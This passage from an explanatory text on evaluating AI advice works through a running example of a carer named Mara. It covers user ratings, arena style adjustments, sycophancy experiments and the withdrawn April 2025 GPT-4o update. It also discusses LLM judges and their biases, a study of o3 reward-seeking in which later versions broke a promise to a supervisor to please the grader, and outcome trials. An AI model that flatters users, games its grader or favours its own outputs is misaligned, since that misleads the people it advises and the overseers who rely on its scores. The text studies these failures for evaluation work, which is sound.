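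In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated advice for a client with a consumer complaint. GPT-4 scored highest on all three criteria, and the human expert scored below every AI model. The contracts professors who compared tutoring answers also preferred AI, so lay preferences may partly reflect quality.

But willingness to act on advice is no evidence that the advice is correct. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for their own legal work and 5,341 reactions from other users. It points out that these users can't assess whether the advice is legally correct, because they lack the expertise to do so. Users would probably favor a reply that wrongly assured Mara that her employer must hold her job, since it is good news.

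### Buttons, scales and return visits

The simplest way to collect users' reactions is to give them thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user might give one because the advice is sound, because it is kind or because it agrees with them. The users who press either button may also differ from those who don't.

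Everyone in a study can rate advice on a satisfaction scale, such as quality from 1 to 7, which records how strongly they feel. The rating doesn't show why they feel that way unless the evaluator asks about clarity, fit and soundness separately.

Evaluators can also ask whether people would use the system again, and developers can count how many do. But a higher return rate can be a sign of worse advice. If answer B solves Mara's problem, she may have no reason to return, whereas after answer C she might come back every week for reassurance.

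Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena collect votes on a much larger scale. Voters write the questions themselves, so they know what they wanted, but they usually vote without having tried the advice.

### Adjusting arena votes for style

Arena votes favour long, neatly formatted replies. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site adjusts for this. They add style to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' scores. With length as the only style feature, the probability that the left-hand reply wins becomes

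P(left wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*u*ₗ − *u*ᵣ + *γz*))).

Here *u*ₗ and *u*ᵣ are the scores of the models on the left and right, and *z* is the difference in length between their replies divided by the combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for more when the replies are short. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens give a *z* of 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The scores and *γ*, the effect of length, are estimated together from all the votes, so the scores compare the models as if their replies had been equally long.

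The full version also adjusts for headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

The same adjustment could apply to Mara's replies. C's 12–8 lead corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If C has 1,500 characters and A has 500, *z* is 0.5. If votes on many other pairs give a *γ* of 0.6, length accounts for 0.30 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.11 means C would be expected to win about 53% of votes against an equally long A, down from 60%.

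Arena later began adjusting its rankings for emoji and tone as well. Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7.

These adjustments are limited because they rely on votes that people happened to cast, not on an experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer reply may be better because it contains more reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes credit the reply deserved. Similarly, if warm replies also tend to agree with the user, the adjustment may not be able to separate the two and could credit tone with an effect that comes from agreement.

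These adjustments don't correct for bad advice either. If an editor cut C to the length of A, removed its emoji and gave it the same headings, it would still tell Mara to resign. An evaluator could add "tells the user what they hope to hear" as another feature, but someone would first have to decide what each user hopes to hear and whether it is true.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

People may prefer agreement even when it makes them behave worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper published in *Science*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Their measure is the number of replies that explicitly endorse the action, divided by the number that explicitly endorse or reject it. They used three sets of messages:

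- In 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- In 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a conflict, the verdict had gone against the person posting. The models sided with that person 51% of the time.
- In 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

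In the headline result, AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the first two sets, because nothing can be 49% more frequent than the forum's 0%. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests. The forum's rate is 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the verdict was that the poster was wrong.

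In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the models could output only a verdict for the forum posts, so the 51% doesn't describe full written advice. They also report that, for the general requests, the median model took an explicit position in only 885 of its 3,027 replies, and the rate covers only those replies. Other ways of counting gave the same overall pattern. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

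The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

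The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

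Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to make things better or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. Asking users how satisfied they were or whether they would return would therefore have favoured the sycophantic adviser, even though people who read its replies were less willing to apologise.

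Participants had little protection against this. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants described the sycophantic and critical versions as objective equally often. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the effect. Similarly, Mara could read C several times without noticing that it never asks what her father wants.

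The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared approval with disapproval and included nothing in between, so a preference for approval doesn't show that people would reject tactful criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. The omission matters most in the live chat, where nobody had established who was at fault. The critical version condemned participants whatever they had done, though some may have been right to feel justified. The live chat therefore shows that an AI can shift people's view of a conflict, but not which version left them with the more accurate view. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how many went on to apologise.

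### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also use ratings to train their models, so users' preference for agreement can change the models' answers. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's answers flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, much as answer C does. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

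In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

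User feedback also failed to reveal the problem when OpenAI tested the update. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

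OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to those checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when trial results are good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with advice that users come to regret, but it would help less with advice that harms someone else, because Mara could remain satisfied with a plan that leaves her sibling to do most of the work.

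### ELEPHANT and the forum's verdict

To check whether models have improved, evaluators need a measure of sycophancy that doesn't depend on users' ratings. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, and they measure four forms of it:

- **Validation** is emotional approval of the user's perspective, such as C's praise for Mara's devotion.
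- **Indirectness** is hedging or vagueness in place of clear guidance, which would count against D.
- **Framing** is accepting the user's assumptions without question, for example that Mara must either resign or leave her father alone.
- **Moral sycophancy** is siding with whoever is asking. A system would show it by telling Mara that her sibling should do more, and then telling the sibling that Mara expects too much.

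For each of the first three, a language model labels every reply 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The score is the average label for the model's replies minus the average for human replies to the same messages, so a score of 0 means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do. Across 11 models, 72% of AI replies to general requests for advice validated the user, compared with 22% of human replies to the same requests. The figures for indirectness were 84% and 21%, and those for framing were 88% and 60%.

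The researchers also looked at data that developers use to train models on people's preferences. In pairs of replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. These differences are statistically significant but so small that an evaluator reading a few pairs wouldn't notice them. Training on many pairs could still noticeably change a model's advice.

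OpenAI released GPT-5 after the withdrawal, with the stated aim of minimising sycophancy. It did better than an older version of GPT-4o on most of the measures. On forum posts where readers had blamed the poster, GPT-5 validated the poster 45 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 76 points for GPT-4o. But it accepted the poster's framing slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

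The forum is a questionable standard for these comparisons because the benchmark takes the top comment as the verdict, and that reflects the views of the Reddit users who vote. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge some of the forum's conflicts. Even when both the top comment and a model's reply had blamed the poster, participants disagreed 27% of the time, judging that the poster was not in the wrong. A model that sides with the poster in such a case may be flattering them, or it may be giving a judgment that many reasonable people share. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, in which the researchers who ran the sycophancy experiments reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect AI to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at different times.

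The moral measure partly avoids this problem by testing whether a model contradicts itself. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 40%, GPT-5 in 22%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 15%.

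However, the result depends on how well the rewriting worked. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang audited the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, while the forum has four, including one for conflicts in which nobody is at fault (Ayad and Mitra, 2026, *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*). A model could therefore indicate that nobody was at fault only by clearing each person, which the benchmark would count as sycophancy.

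### Engaging with a view without giving way to it

A measure that counts validation as a fault can also penalise ordinary tact. Isley and colleagues distinguish receptiveness (showing that one has understood and considered another person's view) from deference (changing one's own judgment to suit that person). Their distinction gives four possible replies when Mara says she wants to resign. The examples here are invented.

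| | Keeps its own judgment | Defers to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | "I can see why you want to be with him. I'd still ask for leave before resigning." | "I can see why you want to be with him. You should resign." |
| Dismissive | "Resigning would be a mistake." | "Resign." |

Only the right-hand column is sycophantic, but scores on common measures of social sycophancy also vary by row. Isley and colleagues scored replies to forum posts on validation, indirectness, framing and positivity. The total score correlated at 0.64 with a separate measure of receptiveness, even though every reply they kept blamed the poster. They then had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive while keeping the same verdict, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments got clearly higher sycophancy scores.

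The 200 participants preferred the receptive versions. Rewriting a person's reply to be more receptive raised its quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but rewriting a model's reply raised it by only 0.13, probably because the models' replies were already quite receptive. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, and said they would rather take their own problem to whoever wrote it. The results were similar among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain them. These are stated preferences and predictions, and nobody tested whether posters listened.

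Isley and colleagues measured deference directly by giving each model the same conflict twice, first in the user's own words and then as a neutral account of other people. A pair scores 1 if the model blames the user less in the first version, 0 if it blames the user more, and ½ if its judgment stays the same. An average of 0.5 means no overall tendency to defer. An evaluator could adapt this for Mara by writing pairs of questions, with the first saying "I want to quit" and the second describing "a 41-year-old woman". If the system favours quitting more strongly in the first version of 6 pairs out of 20, less strongly in 2 and equally in 12, the score is (6 + 12 × ½)/20 = 0.60.

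GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. These scores are encouraging, but the test covers only one way a user can influence a model. It doesn't show what happens when Mara argues back, and Anthropic's researchers found that sycophancy doubled in real conversations when users did that.

Telling a model to be more receptive can make it more deferential. With that instruction, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model instead wrote its reply and then revised the wording while keeping its judgment, both became much more receptive and their scores stayed close to 0.5.

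The evaluator of Mara's replies can use the same idea to find out why users liked C. An editor rewrites A to acknowledge how frightening the falls must have been, but leaves the plan unchanged. If new users prefer the warmer A to C by 13 to 7, much of C's appeal probably came from its manner, and A's author can learn from it. If they still choose C by 12 to 8, they may want someone to tell them to quit.

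### How the question changes the answer

The wording of the question matters as much for users as for experts. Suppose the evaluator asks the 20 users several more specific questions about the original A and C. These results are invented.

| Question | Choose A | Choose C |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you like more? | 8 | 12 |
| Which would you follow? | 11 | 9 |
| Which would you want a friend in Mara's position to get? | 14 | 6 |
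| A month later, which do you think was better advice? | 15 | 5 |

How much people like a reply depends mostly on how it feels to read, so C's warmth counts for a lot. Asking which reply they would follow makes them think about handing in their notice, and some who enjoyed C may realise they wouldn't. The question about a friend removes the pleasure of being praised. It may also improve their judgment, since psychologists have found that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than their own.

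Asking users later which advice they prefer gives them time to talk to their families, look at their savings and find out about leave. But people who have already resigned may defend their decision, and those whose decision turned out badly may blame the advice for bad luck. The evaluator should report how many people did not reply, because those who had the hardest month may be the least likely to answer.

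Rewording the question doesn't always change which reply people prefer. Respondents favoured the receptive replies on all three of Isley and colleagues' questions, perhaps because the two versions in each pair reached the same verdict. Wording probably matters more when one reply is pleasant and the other is sound.

If everyone answers all four questions, someone who has just said that they like C may choose it again to seem consistent. Giving each question to a separate, randomly chosen group avoids this but takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in C's support from 60% to 45%, the evaluator would need about 170 people per question. Even the answer to "Which would you follow?" is only a prediction. Finding out whether people follow the advice and benefit from it takes an outcome study.

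## Using a language model as the judge

All the methods so far need people to read the replies, which becomes impractical in a large test. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) checked Google's AI-written answers to about 3,500 health questions against 41,180 criteria that physicians had written. The researchers had no clinical training and couldn't have marked that many criteria by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do the marking. A language model that grades or compares answers is called an LLM judge.

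### How the judge works

To apply a rubric, the evaluator gives the model Mara's question, one reply and one criterion, and asks whether the reply meets the criterion. After the model has judged every criterion, a program combines the verdicts using the rubric's weights. The evaluator can also send all the criteria at once, which takes less compute, or ask for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no. None of these methods fixes a faulty rubric, so answer D still gets a perfect score if a judge applies Mara's original rubric without error.

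The model reads a question and two replies, then picks the better reply or declares a tie. The order of the replies can affect its choice, so the evaluator runs each comparison twice, swapping the replies the second time.

| Pair | Choice with A on the left | Choice with A on the right | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | Tie |
| A and C | A | A | A wins |
| A and D | D | D | D wins |

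The judge chose the left-hand reply both times it compared A and B, so their tie doesn't show that it rates them equally. It chose D over A in both orders, but the human experts preferred A by 14 to 6.

Several models can also stand in for a panel, with a majority vote deciding each comparison. Asking one model ten times only shows how consistent that model is. Even using different models may add little over the best one alone. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had models compare 576 pairs of answers to clinical cases, using only pairs on which all the clinicians had given the same verdict. The best judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, had a kappa of 0.58 with the clinicians, compared with 0.56 for a majority vote of three models that included Gemma.

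### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should compare its verdicts with human judgments that played no part in choosing the judge or writing its instructions. Otherwise the evaluator might tune the instructions to suit those particular judgments. The comparison should use the same kinds of replies and criteria as the real test, and at least two people should judge each item to show how closely people agree.

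For yes-or-no criteria, a common measure is macro-F1. The F1 for one verdict, such as "met", is

F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of times the judge and the person both give that verdict, *FP* the number of times only the judge does, and *FN* the number of times only the person does. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

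Suppose a person decides that 80 of 100 replies to Mara offer a reversible step, and two judges mark the same replies.

| | Judge that always says "met" | Judge that tells replies apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 80 | 70 |
| Both say "not met" | 0 | 14 |
| Only the judge says "met" | 20 | 6 |
| Only the person says "met" | 0 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 84% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.64 |
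| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Agreement differs by only four percentage points, although the first judge never recognises a reply that fails.

OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench. In separate tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B each agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a random 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts and found a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on the full set of 29,511 items and found 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

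This is a low standard, because the physicians split on 22.5% of the items. A model can match only one of two people who disagree, so it could match at most about 89% of the verdicts. A model could score higher than the physicians by predicting the verdict most of them would give, including any mistake most of them make. The result suggests that either model could replace one more physician of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are correct.

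The test also leaves out much of the rubric. It covers only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, so the scores don't show how well either model applies the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

A more capable model won't necessarily agree with people more often. On the clinical pairs in *MeditronFO*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians 65.5% of the time, while Gemma, which anyone can download, agreed 76.6%.

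### Simple instructions

One might expect a judge to do better with more elaborate instructions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a model score a single text. They used four sets of texts that people had already scored:

- 235 persuasive essays by school students
- 48 answers to specialist biology questions
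- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier
- 596 replies to harmful requests, scored for how far the model complied

The researchers measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the human score, as a share of the scale's width. On a scale from −3 to 3, an error of 0.10 is 0.6 points. The table shows the errors for GPT-4.1. A dash means the researchers did not try that method on that set.

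| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rubric that a model has rewritten in more detail | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| One item at a time | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Instructions that software has tuned | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

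The simplest method was best or nearly best on every set. The headline result is a reduction in error, compared with weaker automated graders, of 9 percentage points for the DNA orders and 21 to 25 points for the harmful requests.

Dev and colleagues suggest that rewriting the rubric can add noise, and that the tuning software may have fitted its instructions too closely to the artificial examples it used. Marking one item at a time did help some weaker models, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

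With the simple prompt, GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than three non-experts on the essays and did about as well as three others on the biology answers. It cost less than a thousandth as much as they did. The groups were very small, the models are old, and none of the tasks involved personal advice. An evaluator with Mara's rubric could reasonably start with one prompt, then use held-out human judgments to check whether separate questions work better.

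The order of the judge's output may matter too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small judges give a verdict before an explanation, after it or without one. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate in five of eight settings, perhaps because a weak judge that explains first can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it.

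### Ranking systems that nobody has rated

A validated judge can extend a human study to newer systems. The contracts professors had compared their colleagues' answers with those of only two AI systems, so Salinas and colleagues used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick to judge answers from other systems. They told it to give roughly equal weight to legal accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a student, to ignore signs of who wrote each answer, and to always choose a winner.

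The researchers tested Maverick, the model used as the judge, on 754 pairs that the professors had judged. For each professor in turn, they removed that person's vote, found the majority verdict among the others, and counted how often the professor and Maverick each matched it. They left out pairs where the other professors' votes were tied or no other professor had voted. Maverick matched the majority verdict about as often as the professor who agreed most with the rest.

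Maverick then judged 42,652 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every AI system ranked above the professors. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did two products that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had access to the casebook. Developers have since released stronger models.

The check is stronger evidence for the gap between AI and professors than for the order of the AI systems. AI answers had won about three-quarters of their comparisons with professors' answers, so a judge that always chose the AI answer would also have matched the majority on most of those pairs. Ranking two strong systems requires finer distinctions, so an evaluator should report agreement on pairs of AI answers separately. Salinas and colleagues are reasonably confident in the broad pattern, but not in the precise order of systems that ranked close together.

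### Biases and how to test for them

Swapping the order of the two replies reveals a judge's preference for one position. The figures in *MeditronFO* imply that the swap changed Gemma's verdict on at least 49 of the 576 pairs, and another model's, Nemotron-3.5, on at least 122. Recording those pairs as ties keeps position from deciding the winner, but it lowered Gemma's agreement with the clinicians from about 79% to 76% because the clinicians usually preferred one answer.

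When Gemma and another judge compared answers from two similar medical models, longer answers had only a slight advantage. The correlation between preference and difference in length was 0.13 to 0.14. Padding answer A with sentences that repeat what it already says tests for length bias directly. If the judge starts to prefer A to B, the extra words caused the change.

Judges may also favour their own writing, or that of related models from the same developer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Those tasks did not involve personal advice, but if the same preference applies there, a judge could rank its own reply to Mara above a better one from a social worker.

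To test whether a judge favours replies from its own model family, we need pairs of replies that people have already compared. Suppose people choose one family's replies in 50 of 100 pairs, a judge from that family chooses them in 62, and judges from two other families choose them in 51 and 49. The extra 12 choices suggest favouritism. Without the human votes, we couldn't rule out that the family's replies were better.

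The choice of judge can reverse a result, sometimes for unclear reasons. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained a small model, EuroLLM-9B, on medical answers written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then compared it with the original. The trained version won 34% of comparisons according to one judge, 51% according to Gemma and 71% according to Muse-Glimmer, which uses the same chat format as gpt-oss. The shared format may not explain the gap, but an evaluator using only one of these judges could have concluded that the training helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on the judge.

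Some judges are also more lenient than others, and the difference depends on the type of criterion. The next table shows HealthBench scores for gpt-oss-120b's own answers. OpenAI published the scores with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues produced the others from their own run of gpt-oss-120b.

| Grader | All cases | Hard cases | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
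| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria for individual cases and stricter on general criteria, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't make their scores comparable. Evaluators should compare systems only when they are scored by the same grader.

Judges miss plain errors too. A clinician found six factual errors and four fabrications in a sample of the same project's training data. Two LLM judges caught three of those errors and one of the fabrications. These numbers are small, but a judge that misses half the errors could easily accept a reply that miscalculates how long Mara's savings will last.

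### When the judge shares the adviser's values

A judge could pass all these tests and still share the adviser's view of a good life. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, all three models ranked growth above connection. If the adviser and the judge both have that preference, the adviser recommends answer A and the judge approves, but their agreement is very weak evidence that A suits Mara better than B.

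Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, found another similarity between models. They scored replies on how soothing or challenging they were, and on whether they supported the person's own informed choice. These two dimensions give five approaches, or personas:

- A Healer comforts people and supports their judgment.
- A Stoic challenges them and supports their judgment.
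- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts them but bypasses their judgment or accepts unsupported claims, as answer C does.
- A Doomer challenges them harshly and offers no way forward.

In 1,280 situations from Reddit, 46% of the human replies were Healers. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91% and nearly 100%. The researchers also calculated an effective number of personas,

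*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of replies with persona *i*. This is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common. It was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing persona collapse. A language model assigned the personas, and using other judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction. More variety isn't necessarily better, since some of the human replies were Enablers or Doomers.

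The three models all favour reassurance despite coming from different developers, so using judges from several developers may not add a different outlook. The study doesn't show that models also favour reassurance when they judge, but that is a plausible risk. If three judges all choose A over B when human experts split five to four, the evaluator should suspect a shared preference before concluding that A is better.

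An evaluator can test whether a judge favors one kind of acceptable answer by using cases where a human panel accepts both a career-first answer and a family-first one. Suppose the experts prefer each kind about half the time over 30 such cases, but the judge picks the career-first answer in 26. A judge with no preference would pick it at least 26 times in less than one of every 10,000 such tests. It would be safer to use that judge to reject unacceptable answers than to choose between acceptable ones.

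### Training on a judge's scores

Developers also train models on judges' scores, as they do on users' ratings, so a judge's slight preference can become a consistent pattern in the model's answers.

More accurate judgments do not always produce better models. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that either marked each criterion yes or no or rated it from 0 to 10. With one of the judges, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, but the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties. If six of a model's eight replies to a question score 0.8, training can't favor the best of the six. However, larger models supplied the "correct" verdicts and graded the final answers, so the study measures success by other models' standards, not people's.

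Choosing replies for their high scores also makes the scores less trustworthy. Kumar and colleagues generated 64 replies to each of 256 situations, used Gemma to pick the best, and scored those picks with Qwen, a model from another family. The improvement in quality was only 56% as large by Qwen's scores as by Gemma's, and the improvement in matching the human adviser's persona was 28% as large. The gap widened as Gemma had more replies to choose from. In a training run on Gemma's quality scores, though, both judges' scores rose by about the same amount, so the problem doesn't always appear.

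The researchers then tried to fix persona collapse in a small open model. Training it to imitate human replies restored variety, but much of its support became enabling and much of its challenge cynical. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the retrained versions below the original model about three-quarters of the time.

In a better method, the researchers first trained the model on its own replies, selected to match the persona of a human reply, and then on Gemma's quality scores. A second group of 159 people expected this model's advice to help more in the long term than the original model's. They liked the two about equally as immediate advice, but thought the new model's advice could do more harm. Evaluators therefore need people to check for harm even when automated scores improve.

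A model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

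| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so beliefs about the grader had much more influence on the later version. These versions had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The study didn't cover advice, but it shows why good scores from a judge are weak evidence about a model trained on such scores. If the model has learned that the judge rewards talk of uncertainty, its replies to Mara may include a lot of it, even where that doesn't help her.

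### A checking routine

An evaluator who uses an LLM judge for advice could check it as follows.

1. Have people mark a random sample of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge's average is 0.72 over 2,000 replies. On 200 of them, the judge averages 0.73 and people average 0.66. A corrected estimate for the full set is 0.72 + (0.66 − 0.73) = 0.65. Because leniency varies, make this correction separately for each type of criterion.
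2. Use judges from at least two families, and avoid any judge that helped train the system. Publish each judge's result as well as the majority's, and send cases where they disagree to people. Include some unanimous cases too, since the judges may share a preference.
3. Plant known faults. Change how long Mara's savings last, add a false promise about her leave or pad a reply, and record how often each judge notices.
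4. Keep some criteria out of training. Suppose a developer trains on Mara's original rubric but holds back "says what would end the trial". If the score on the original criteria rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the share of replies meeting the held-out one rises only from 55% to 57%, the model has probably learned the rubric more than it has learned to advise.
5. Repeat the human audit whenever the system, the judge or the judge's instructions change. A judge that agreed with people about last year's replies may be wrong about replies that a developer has since trained to please it.

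## Measuring what happens to people who receive the advice

Users, experts and LLM judges can all rate a reply to Mara minutes after the system writes it, but their ratings don't measure what she does next. Outcome studies measure what people do after they receive advice, and the best ones are trials, in which researchers randomly assign who gets which advice.

### Why one life is not enough

Suppose Mara follows answer B and moves in for six months, and her father doesn't fall again. He might also not have fallen if she had followed answer A and kept working, but nobody can observe what would have happened, so this result doesn't show that B was better advice. She can't compare the two by trying A afterwards, because her father will be older, her savings will be smaller, and the two of them will have lived together. Judging B by this one result would also repeat the outcome bias that Baron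 and Hershey measured.

Asking Mara a year later doesn't settle the matter either, because her time as a carer may have changed her preferences.

Even a study of many people shows only an average. Suppose 60 of 100 carers do well after getting answer A, and 70 of 100 similar carers do well after getting B. B may have helped ten people and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40 who would have done badly with A and harmed 30 who would have done well. Both cases give the same totals, so a trial can show that B works better on average without showing that it was better for Mara.

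### Designing a trial

An evaluator could recruit people who are deciding how to care for an ageing parent and give half of them an AI adviser. The conclusions the trial supports would depend on what the other half gets.

| The comparison group gets | The trial shows whether |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the trial ends | Using the system is better than carrying on as before |
| Whatever they would normally use | It is better than searching online or asking a friend |
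| A printed guide for carers | It is better than standard written information |
| A chat with the same AI about something else | The advice adds anything to the conversation |
| A different AI adviser | One system's advice serves people better than the other's |

An AI system's advice can easily help people more than no advice would, but no more than a printed guide. People who get no advice may also feel neglected and report a worse month, which makes the system look more helpful than it is.

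Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask an AI system about a parent's care probably differ from those who don't. They may be younger or more worried, or have fewer friends to ask. Assigning people at random makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. The evaluator then has to include everyone in each group in the comparison, including people who ignored the advice. People who follow advice may be more energetic or have easier problems, so comparing only them would bring back the differences that random assignment removed.

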